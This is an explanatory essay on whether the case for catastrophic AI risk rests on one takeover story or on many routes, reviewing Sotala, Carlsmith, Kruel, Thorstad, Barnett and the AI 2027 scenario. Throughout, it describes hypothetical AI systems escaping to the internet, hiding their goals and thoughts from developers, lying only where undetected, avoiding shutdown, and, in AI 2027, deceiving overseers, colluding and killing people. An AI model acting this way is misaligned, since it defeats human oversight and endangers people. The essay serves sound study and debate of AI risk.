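# Many Routes or One Story: The Disjunctive Case for Catastrophic AI Risk

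## Single-story and many-route arguments about AI catastrophe

A number of researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe, and some of them think it could end in human extinction. Many of the best-known arguments follow one sequence of events in which a laboratory builds a very capable AI, the AI escapes, and it takes over the world. A single-story account is an argument that depends on one such sequence or is told through one. Other writers describe several separate routes to disaster and argue that any one of them could be enough.

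Critics usually target the takeover story. They point out that many things must happen for it to come true, pick a step they find implausible, and conclude that the danger is not serious. Kaj Sotala's 2018 book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* responds to them by describing other routes to catastrophe. Sotala counts any serious damage to human well-being on a global scale that causes ten million or more deaths as a catastrophe, which includes outcomes short of extinction.

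### The classic takeover story

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a blog post about the chapter, Sotala complained that most discussion of the subject had followed a single script. In that script, a research group develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The AGI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI and uses that skill to make itself superintelligent. It escapes to the internet, secretly gathers money and influence, and then strikes, taking control of the planet from humanity.

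Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, broke much the same story into five steps:

1. Humans build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own software or hardware.
2. The seed AI produces a more intelligent AI, which produces a more intelligent one again, and so on.
3. One or more superintelligent AIs result, significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.
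4. These AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
5. They use that advantage to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

The phrase in step 4 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". How much advantage is enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks. Sotala therefore also used a lower standard, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe even if the AI has no prospect of ruling it.

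Where the story ends depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum separate steps 4 and 5 because they assume for their model, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, instead treat the permanent loss of human influence over civilization's long-term course as an existential outcome, even if everyone stays alive and prosperous. On that view, an irreversible step 4 is already a catastrophe, so critics have one fewer step to doubt.

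### Takeoff

Takeoff is the process by which AI becomes far more capable than humanity, and it covers steps 2 and 3 above. Writers classify takeoffs by speed and by the number of AIs involved.

In Barrett and Baum's usage, a hard takeoff happens too fast for humans to intervene, while a soft takeoff is slow enough for them to step in along the way. A hard takeoff need not begin as soon as the system is switched on. Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish translation of the 2018 chapter, allows for a long period of gradual progress before the AI reaches some crucial level of capability and takes off. Developers must get the design of the seed AI right before a hard takeoff starts, whereas they could correct the system during a soft one.

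In an individual takeoff, a single AI becomes so powerful that it dominates humanity by itself. In a collective takeoff, a large population of AIs trade and cooperate, and together they overtake the human economy without any one of them dominating humanity alone. The classic story combines a hard takeoff with an individual one, but collective takeoffs can be hard too. Sotala cites Hall's 2008 argument that once enough AIs had joined in a network, they would do better trading with each other than with slower-thinking humans, and their economy could then grow very quickly.

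### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

The conclusion of a conjunctive argument requires every one of several conditions to hold (A and B and C), while the conclusion of a disjunctive argument follows if any one of them holds (A or B or C). Given the same three conditions, a conclusion can be much more likely when any one is enough than when all three are required.

Suppose that three conditions each have a 50% chance of being true, and that they are independent, so learning whether one is true doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The chance that at least one is true is 100% minus the 12.5% chance that all three are false, or 87.5%. Similarly, three coin tosses have eight equally likely results, of which one is all heads and seven include at least one head.

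A fourth condition, also at 50%, would push the two figures further apart, to 6.25% and 93.75%. If the conditions tended to come true or fail together, the figures would be closer, and if the original three always did so, both would be 50%. If the conditions tended to exclude one another, the figures could be further apart. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes the two kinds of model by a weaker rule that holds whether or not the conditions are independent. The disaster is at most as probable as its least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as probable as its most probable condition in a disjunctive one.

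Real cases mix the two. A disaster might happen if A and B both hold, or if C does. The table gives the chance of disaster under each arrangement when three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, and the chance that remains if A is shown to be false.

| The disaster happens if | Chance at the start | Chance once A is refuted |
|---|---|---|
| A and B and C | 12.5% | 0% |
| (A and B) or C | 62.5% | 50% |
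| A or B or C | 87.5% | 75% |

The refutation of A is equally good in all three rows, but it eliminates the danger in the top row and barely reduces it in the other two.

A commenter on the post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* called the choice a false dichotomy, because any yes-or-no outcome that depends on a set of yes-or-no conditions can be rewritten as a list of alternative chains, or equally as a chain of lists. This is correct as logic, so nobody can settle the debate over AI risk by calling the risk conjunctive. The risk depends on how many separate chains the list contains and how probable each one is, which in turn depend on facts about AI and the people who build it.

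### AND gates and OR gates

Engineers have a standard diagram for such mixtures, called a fault tree. It starts from an unwanted event at the top and branches downward into the events and conditions that could cause it. Each branching point is a gate. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below it happens, while for an OR gate any one of the things below is enough. Analysts have used fault trees to study nuclear power plants, homeland security and the risk of nuclear war, and Barrett and Baum applied them to AI.

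Part of Barrett and Baum's tree shows both. An OR gate joins the ways humans could create a seed AI: designing something new, whole brain emulation (running a simulation of a complete human brain on a computer), or some other method. An AND gate joins the requirements for brain emulation: a sufficiently detailed brain scan, software that translates the scan into a digital model, and a computer that runs the model. Proving that no scanner could ever capture enough detail would rule out brain emulation, but humans could still create a seed AI by designing something new.

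Anyone drawing the tree also has to say when they do not know which gate belongs where. Barrett and Baum sort the measures that might keep an AI's goals safe into those that developers build in beforehand and those that they apply during takeoff. They could not tell whether both sets have to fail before the goals become unsafe or whether one failure is enough, so they labeled the gate "AND/OR?". If each set had an even chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of unsafe goals would be 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate. More careful estimates of each set's chance of failing would not remove that difference.

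### The capability claim and the value claim

Most arguments for AI risk combine two claims, which Sotala's chapter separates. The capability claim is that an AI could become able to seriously harm human well-being. The value claim is that an AI could act on values that conflict with human ones, and do serious harm as a result. On this account, an AI is a threat only if it has both the capability to do serious harm and conflicting values, so an AND gate joins the two claims. They match the two branches at the top of Barrett and Baum's tree, in which an AI takes off and gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe.

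This limits what a many-route argument can achieve. Sotala's chapter describes ways the capability claim could be true and leaves a full analysis of the value claim to others. A critic who could show that every powerful AI will share human values would still have an answer to the argument, no matter how many ways an AI could become dangerous.

Sienicki and Sienicki, in one of the most recent many-route accounts, count harmful human use among the starting points of catastrophe, along with misaligned AI, organizational failure and competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems. When people misuse an AI, the system may be working exactly as its makers intended, and the dangerous values are the user's. As Sotala words it, the value claim is about the AI's own values, so a proof that AIs will be benign would not remove this danger unless the AIs also refused to be misused.

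### Whether one broken step is enough

The dispute is over whether the case for AI risk fails if someone refutes one step of the classic takeover story.

Sotala's chapter describes how the argument usually goes. Critics correctly point out that the scenario, though plausible, is not inevitable, and that it would be avoided if any one of its key premises were false. They then dismiss the whole analysis as fatally flawed. That conclusion follows only if the scenario is the sole route to catastrophe, which needs a separate argument.

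The step that critics have doubted most is the hard takeoff, in which an AI races ahead of its makers in one leap. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes how people could lose control of AI even if that never happens. Companies automate work because machines are cheaper, faster or more reliable, and the pressure to automate continues after each task is done. AI systems that began as simple tools could gradually gain responsibilities until they controlled large parts of society. Sotala concludes that blocking one pathway is not enough to keep AI under control, because people have to deal with all of them.

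That does not make the gradual version likely, because it has its own conditions. People must hand over a great deal, they must lose the practical ability to take it back, and the systems in charge must at some point act against them. Each alternative also depends on a series of conditions, which a critic may test one by one. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that evidence for one step does not automatically support a whole pathway. They also hold that anyone who blocks one pathway must consider the alternatives, and the weaknesses the pathways share, before drawing conclusions about the overall risk.

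A route is one way of meeting one requirement for catastrophe, such as gaining power or the freedom to act. A scenario is a full combination of routes that ends in catastrophe. In the classic takeover scenario, the AI gains power by rapid self-improvement and the freedom to act by escaping.

Writers on the question have taken four main positions. One is the chain objection, which holds that catastrophe is improbable because it requires too many things to be true at once. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, an essay against donating to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (a research nonprofit, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), makes this objection and calls the case for AI risk "strongly conjunctive". The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also models the risk as a chain, with six conditions that must all hold, but he does so to argue for concern.

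Defenders of reasoning from a single scenario think that working through it in detail is a good way to prepare, especially if it is the most dangerous one. Sotala agrees with much of this, since a society that could cope with an AI capable of world domination could probably cope with a weaker one too.

Sotala argues that an AI could gain dangerous power by several routes and freedom of action by several others. These routes combine into many scenarios, so refuting one scenario still leaves the others. He concedes that critics are right to complain about stories loaded with specific details, and thinks the remedy is to stop relying on any one story.

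Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and reverses the chain objection. He thinks survival needs a long series of things to go right, and disaster happens if enough of them do not. If his list had only three requirements, each independent and with an even chance of being met, the 12.5% in the example above would be humanity's chance of survival.

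## The objection that AI catastrophe needs a long chain of events

Critics and defenders of the takeover story were already arguing in 2008 about whether an AI takeover needs a long chain of events or could happen in several ways. Late that year, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the hard takeoff, which they called "foom," in a series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

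Hanson cited the history of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team used computer tools to design better computer tools in the 1960s and demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Hanson thought that if a small group with self-improving tools could ever race ahead of everyone else, this one was a good candidate. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced almost nobody. He argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and asked why a lone AI should be any different.

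### Three grounds for one event

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), a post from the later part of the debate, Yudkowsky gave three grounds for expecting a hard takeoff:

- Computing power per dollar keeps doubling while humans do the research. Once computers do the research, the improvement could feed on itself.
- Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar in design, yet humans are far more powerful. Small improvements near the human level may therefore bring large gains.
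- Human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, while an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware.

He called these grounds "to some extent disjunctive", because a hard takeoff could happen even if only one of them were true. He also thought it a good sign that he could compress each into a slogan, since this suggested his case did not need every detail to be true.

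Yudkowsky then estimated how long a takeoff would last. A 2-gigahertz processor takes about six days to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations in sequence and about 160 years to perform 10<sup>19</sup>. Counted in powers of ten, that gap is narrow, so he expected a takeoff to last either less than a week or more than a century. He admitted that the calculation was naive, and it depends heavily on the choice of scale, since the gap includes every takeoff lasting months, years or decades.

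One reader, whom a later commenter calls Phil, was disappointed that Yudkowsky first recommended imagining several futures and then went back to "concentrating all your strength into one prediction". Phil complained that critics kept saying other outcomes were possible, and Yudkowsky kept answering that foom was possible, as if this made it inevitable. Another commenter put the chance that a single AI would suddenly improve itself and take over the world below 1%, but added that even a 1% risk is serious.

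Phil had a point about the structure of the argument. Yudkowsky's three grounds are alternative reasons to expect a hard takeoff, which is still only one step in the takeover story. Suppose each ground has an independent 50% chance of being enough to produce a hard takeoff. The chance of a hard takeoff is then 87.5%. If catastrophe also requires the AI to gain decisive power and to have values that conflict with ours, each with a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 22%. Adding more grounds for a hard takeoff could never raise it above 25%.

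### Kruel's premises

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, made this into a general objection. At the time, people at the Singularity Institute were saying that many separate lines of reasoning supported their concern. Kruel quoted a draft by Luke Muehlhauser that compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can happen by many different paths.

Kruel's answer in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* uses the example of Mary, who may or may not buy something at the supermarket. Kruel does not even know whether Mary is a human or a dog. The purchase looks likely in a disjunctive argument that lists her possible reasons (she is hungry, she is thirsty, she needs a coffee machine), and less likely in a conjunctive argument that lists what it requires (money, a need, an open supermarket). If the supermarket is closed, she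 cannot buy anything there, however many reasons she has.

He agreed that AGI could be dangerous in many ways if he granted several assumptions, but he disputed those assumptions. As he read the institute's list, every alternative relied on AGI and on explosive recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, so the whole list could be no more probable than those two assumptions. He also thought that the terms looked simple only because they were vague, and that defining them precisely would reveal many more statements that all had to be true.

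The point about shared assumptions is sound and is the best argument in the post. The point about vagueness is weaker. Each precise version of a claim is less probable than the vague one, but the vague claim covers many precise versions. For example, an AI that could not improve itself explosively within a week might still improve itself dangerously within a year.

Kruel also distrusted arguments that had no measurements behind them. He wrote that a layman who read a convincing blog post might put the chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the universe at 20% and be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He quotes a 2011 interview in which Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that the institute's work would be useful only given "the conjunction of a large number of questionable things".

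One commenter replied that Kruel had shown only that the risk *might* be a long chain, since he had not said what the links were. He listed them in 2012, in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. For an AI to "go foom", he wrote, all of these must be true:

1. Fast, and therefore dangerous, recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
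4. It is the default outcome of creating AGI.
5. Humans will develop AGI quickly.

He defended each one separately. Antimatter bombs are physically possible, but making enough antimatter to match the Hiroshima bomb would take two billion years, so a technology can be physically possible without being economically feasible. A company that built a question-answering machine would not want it to take over the universe to check a sum, so he saw no reason to expect runaway improvement by default. And if AGI arrived gradually, people could learn from small mistakes.

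Kruel then assumed that all five were true and added four conditions for donating to the institute. It had to be able to solve the problem of making AI safe. Its research could not increase the risk, and could not lead to something worse than extinction, such as a half-finished "friendly" AI that makes life a permanent hell. Finally, it had to be the right time to support the institute. Since all of these had to hold as well, he thought the institute was probably a bad choice of charity.

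The first three premises on Kruel's list amount to the third alone, because anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. Kruel also gave no probabilities, and without them we can infer little from the number of premises. Five independent premises have a 59% chance of all being true if each is 90% likely, but a 3% chance if each is 50% likely. The fourth premise is also stronger than necessary, because a hard takeoff does not have to be the default if one project's AI is enough to cause a catastrophe.

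Some of his supporting arguments started long disputes. In one that readers did not settle, Kruel asked whether a hundred of today's best scientists and strategists, sent back in time with machine guns, could destroy the Roman Empire, and thought they would run out of ammunition. A reader answered "530 Spaniards", referring to the conquest of the Aztecs. Others replied that Rome was much stronger than the Aztecs, and that knowledge is of little use without the industry to apply it. One reader suggested that a mind running on a computer might have thousands of years of thinking time, and another answered that building things would still take as long as before.

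Kruel also argued that an AI could not hide a plan for world domination, because its makers could inspect its algorithms. This argument has become less convincing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that developers still understand little about how their systems work, and that the tools for inspecting them can give plausible but misleading explanations.

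### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith laid out the most careful chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI safety. He set out to estimate how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

Carlsmith's chain concerns systems he calls APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, business strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it models the world well enough to represent what it could do with more power. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

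| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
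| Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. The probabilities can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent, because each one already takes the earlier premises into account. The chance that premises A and B both hold is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, is his estimate for a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His estimate for the world as it stood in 2021 was 5.4%, shown in the last column.

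Carlsmith's chain differs from the one Kruel attacked in that it does not assume recursive self-improvement, a very fast takeoff or a single AI in charge. He points out that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single human rules the world.

Much of Carlsmith's doubt about the middle premises comes from what he calls warning shots, cases in which people catch weaker systems lying, breaking out of test environments or taking resources. He expected a good number of these before any severe failure and thought they might prompt recalls, regulation or bans, but he did not think they would be enough. Developers who penalize a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies they can detect, and more capable systems will be better at predicting what people will notice. Competition may also push companies to deploy systems they know are unsafe. He compared the problem to climate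 change, which scientists first calculated in 1896 and governments have still not solved.

This layout lets readers see where they disagree and how much the disagreement matters. Someone certain that APS systems are coming can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. Someone who gives the alignment premise 20% instead of 40% gets 2.6%. Readers can't do this with Kruel's list, because he never said how doubtful each premise was.

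The total varies widely, though, from about 0.1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for every premise. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In response to the complaint that long chains push estimates down, he also tried a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gave about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

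In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%, and the August 2024 revision of his report keeps that figure. He did not publish new numbers for the six premises, so readers cannot tell what changed his mind. Doubling the 40% for the alignment premise would be enough alone, but so would smaller increases to several premises.

### What the 5% leaves out

Carlsmith described his result as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. His premises leave out some possible cases. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or accidentally deploy a system that nobody found attractive to deploy. A system too weak to count as APS might also seek power. He guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* pointed out that he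 still treated the figure for his six premises as roughly the whole risk from power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith's calculation also excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and cases in which a misaligned system causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. Misaligned systems could also kill ten million people, Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, without permanently disempowering everyone, as Carlsmith's calculation requires. A reader who uses Sotala's threshold would have to start from the 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar damage and estimate a different last step.

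The chain is still a reasonable argument as long as readers take the 5% as an estimate for one family of scenarios. Carlsmith also had a doubt that supports the critics. His whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

### The chain since 2025

Carlsmith still makes the argument, and he published its six premises again in a 2025 book chapter. That November, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He still put the chance that frontier AI will destroy or disempower humanity in double digits. Other people worried about AI also present the risk as a chain of claims. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, breaks the case into five core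 claims, among them that AIs with long-term goals "may" seek power and that they "could" succeed. Claims worded like this are easier to defend than Carlsmith's, but nobody can multiply them into an estimate of the risk.

The most detailed recent criticism, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), disputes two of Carlsmith's premises: that alignment is difficult and that misaligned systems will seek power. It argues that both rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so many different agents will pursue it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful. But money would also help him with many of his goals, and he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In his view, Carlsmith's argument works only if AIs want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept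 the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

Thorstad finds no good argument for this stronger claim. Developers will probably misalign their systems to some degree, but an AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned and harmless. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is fair evidence that language models understand what people want better than the simple game-playing agents in older examples of misalignment, but weaker evidence about what they would do. A model can give the right answer in a chat and still act differently when pursuing a goal, and Carlsmith's worry about lies that escape detection applies here too.

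Thorstad also examines a 2021 mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that in certain models of decision-making, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favor keeping options open. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single outcome, so most agents would avoid it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would go there. If they would, developers could easily make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. If they would not, because a clever agent would see that all these states are much alike, then counting outcomes reveals little about what agents will do.

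Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments for the two premises fail, which does not show that the premises are false. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise notes that this group of critics reports a lack of support for the claim that AIs will seek power by default, not that the claim is false. A reader persuaded by Thorstad should lower Carlsmith's figures for both premises, but the size of the reduction is a matter of judgment. Halving both would reduce the overall estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%.

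In a more popular form of the objection, the links in the chain are human decisions. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, and reconstruct it from remarks by the psychologist Steven Pinker, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and others. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points; Pinker, for example, advised against building a doomsday computer at all.

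Swoboda and colleagues think most of these chances to prevent a catastrophe come too late. Once a superintelligence exists, it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off. Not building it is a more promising option, but people would have to recognize the danger in time and cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

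The reply to critics about the late checkpoints assumes an AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything, as in the classic story. Against a weaker AI, those checkpoints would offer more protection. The dispute over the early checkpoint does not depend on that assumption, because it is about how people behave under competitive pressure. The critics are right that people will have chances to intervene, but this is reassuring only if people are likely to take them.

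In 2016 Schmidt suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning that AI poses an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. Someone who uses AI to design a biological weapon does not need a superintelligence, an automated economy or a machine that resists being switched off, so most of the checkpoints would not apply.

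## The case for reasoning from one detailed scenario

Kruel and other critics of the takeover story treat its many steps as a weakness. Some people who use the story don't expect events to follow it exactly. They use it because an extreme case is a good test for proposed safeguards, and because readers can examine a detailed story step by step, which is hard to do with a general warning.

### The extreme case as a test

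Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known argument from the extreme case. In Sotala's summary, an AGI could become superintelligent, which would enable it to take over the world. Bostrom did not need to show that this was likely. In Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, he warned against taking any chances with superintelligence, even if it is only a remote possibility, because it could end civilization. He wanted research on controlling it to start immediately, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or how much time remained.

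*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had already made a similar case using an example from engineering. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's income assumes that half the expected number of people will cross, while a cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

Yudkowsky wanted the designers of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that helps people and does not harm them, to think like the bridge engineer. If a method kept an AI friendly even when it had advanced nanotechnology, the method would probably also work for an AI that ran a city's traffic. A method that worked for the traffic AI might fail for the powerful one. He listed many assumptions of this kind, including these:

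| Question | Assumption that makes safety easier | Assumption to design for |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the AI take to far surpass humans? | Months or years | Hours or weeks |
| Can people switch off the first version if it goes wrong? | Yes | No, so developers must avoid any fatal error |
| Does the AI need human cooperation? | Yes | No, it has its own nanotechnology |
| Can developers see what it is thinking? | Yes | No, it could probably hide unfriendly thoughts |
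| How many AIs are there? | One | Many, with different goals |

Yudkowsky also noted that a faulty traffic AI endangers a few million people, while an AI with nanotechnology endangers billions. With about six billion people alive in 2001, a 0.1% chance of losing everyone meant six million expected deaths, about as bad as the certain loss of a large city. He thought planners should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities, though without following this arithmetic strictly.

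Sotala accepts this reasoning as long as the extreme case has a plausible chance of happening.

Yudkowsky assumed a single, very powerful AI both out of caution and because he thought it was the most likely outcome. In later writing he added that assuming large jumps in intelligence discourages people from proposing to build AI without really understanding it. A reader can reject his forecast and still use the extreme case to test safeguards. But a writer who switches between forecasting and testing safeguards can easily start treating a worst case as the expected one.

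### Where the bridge comparison fails

A safeguard against the most powerful AI might do little about a weaker one, because AI could be dangerous in several different ways. By contrast, a bridge that can carry a tank can also carry a minivan, because both test its strength in the same way.

For example, governments might try to prevent any AI from taking over the world by keeping several rival AIs about equally powerful. None of them could dominate the others, but each might still be able to start a pandemic. Sotala points out that rivalry could lead to an earlier attack, because an AI that expects a rival to move first has a reason to act while its own chances are still poor. The result could be hundreds of millions of deaths without a takeover, an outcome that his term "major strategic advantage" is meant to cover.

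Yudkowsky partly anticipated this problem in his list. The classic story has one AI, but he considered that the easier case and wanted designers to prepare for a world with millions of AIs, where a single unfriendly one could severely damage humanity. A safeguard that fails for one AI in a million would be excellent for a single AI. With a million AIs and independent failures, there would be a 63% chance that at least one turned unfriendly.

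Safety margins also have drawbacks. Yudkowsky warned that designers can always make their assumptions so pessimistic that the problem becomes impossible. He recommended overdesign mainly where it takes little extra effort. For instance, he wanted an AI's friendliness to survive memory errors caused by radiation, although he expected the first AIs to run on ordinary computers. But developers in a race may be unwilling to add even modest margins.

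Governments that accept the extreme case may draw a very different lesson from it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three groups:

- **Dominance:** whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it and will gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
- **Extinction:** humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and will die out or permanently lose its power.
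- **Replacement:** AI will do much of the work that people do now, but will not make anyone all-powerful or cause human extinction.

People in the dominance and extinction groups broadly agree about how powerful AI will become, but disagree about whether its makers can control it. A government that expects to keep control has a reason to race for superintelligence. Its rivals have a reason to spy on the leading project, or even attack it, before it succeeds. So although assuming that AI will be extremely powerful is cautious for an engineer designing safeguards, it can make international politics more dangerous.

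### If world domination is unlikely

An analysis that deals only with world domination will seem irrelevant to readers who find it implausible. The researcher Matthew Barnett has outlined a case for their view. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that some AIs will have values that conflict with ours and will hide them while they are weak, but he doubts that one AI, or a group acting as one, could later take over the world.

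Barnett starts with how people, companies and countries share power today. Wealth, revenue and national power are very unequal, but one party rarely holds more than about 80% of the total. He expects power among AIs to follow a similar pattern. Different projects will train different AIs, and even copies of the same AI might not want the same things. AIs may get better at coordinating, but he expects this to happen gradually, giving people time to notice and respond.

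He also thinks that an AI able to take over might prefer not to. War is wasteful and risky, and defeating people who pose no threat would bring little benefit. Barnett expects AIs to trade and compromise within a legal system descended from ours. People could keep many of their rights and much of their wealth, even if they became powerless compared with AIs.

Several readers disagreed. One suggested that Barnett also consider how power is distributed among biological species, which is much less reassuring because humans dominate the rest. The same reader said that people would remain an indirect threat to an AI as long as they could build new AIs with different goals. And for an AI that could go on to use most of the sun's energy, the losses from a war on Earth might be negligible.

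Another reader thought that misaligned AIs might have to act quickly. If they gained a large advantage over people, they might expect it to be temporary, because people would be using AI to make progress on alignment. Barnett replied that this assumes misaligned AIs would unite against people, which he disputes. He agreed, though, that a very rapid shift of power to AIs would be hard to manage peacefully.

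Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at "maybe 10%", and thought it might be significantly higher in the very long run. This is a good reason to doubt that takeover is the default outcome, but not to stop preparing for one, since Yudkowsky's argument about stakes applies even at 0.1%. Barnett's critique is a stronger objection to an analysis that considers only takeover. His own alternative, in which people own property but depend on much more powerful AIs to respect their rights, is also dangerous. As one reader pointed out, groups with military power have often seized what others owned.

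Some defenders of the takeover story have tried to make it depend on fewer assumptions. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used historical analogies to argue that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved slowly. Kokotajlo planned to write a better version, but gave up when he realized the argument contained a big mistake.

### AI 2027 and the value of detail

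Working from one scenario also forces writers to be specific. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people usually discuss extinction from AI in vague terms, and few accounts explain step by step how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat.

The best-known attempt to reason from one detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and in 2021 he wrote a similar account of how AI might develop up to 2026.

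In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in early 2027, and the two countries race to build better ones. By autumn, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is much better at AI research than any person. Its human overseers find evidence that it has been deceiving them, and the news leaks. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

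The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. People give the new system more and more control, the American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down, goes back to an older model whose reasoning people can read, and builds safer systems from it. Humanity survives, but a small group of people has enormous power.

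AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess about what superhuman AI might look like, based on current trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added a hopeful one to show how things might go better from roughly the same starting point. They did not recommend the choices that people make in the hopeful ending.

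Because the authors gave dates and numbers, other people could find specific mistakes. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal showed that one of the curves in the model behind the timeline predicted superhuman coding ability within a few years almost regardless of how capable current systems were. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model.

In early 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that most of the qualitative ones were on track, but that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. For example, they had expected AI to solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025, but the best published score that summer was about 75%. In late 2025 they released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding a few years later than before, and in spring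 2026 they moved their own estimates part of the way back toward the earlier dates.

Detailed scenarios have an advantage over vague warnings, which rarely get this kind of scrutiny. But the predictions the authors have graded come from the least controversial part of the story. Coding scores provide little evidence about whether an AI like Agent-4 would deceive its makers, or whether officials would keep using it if it did.

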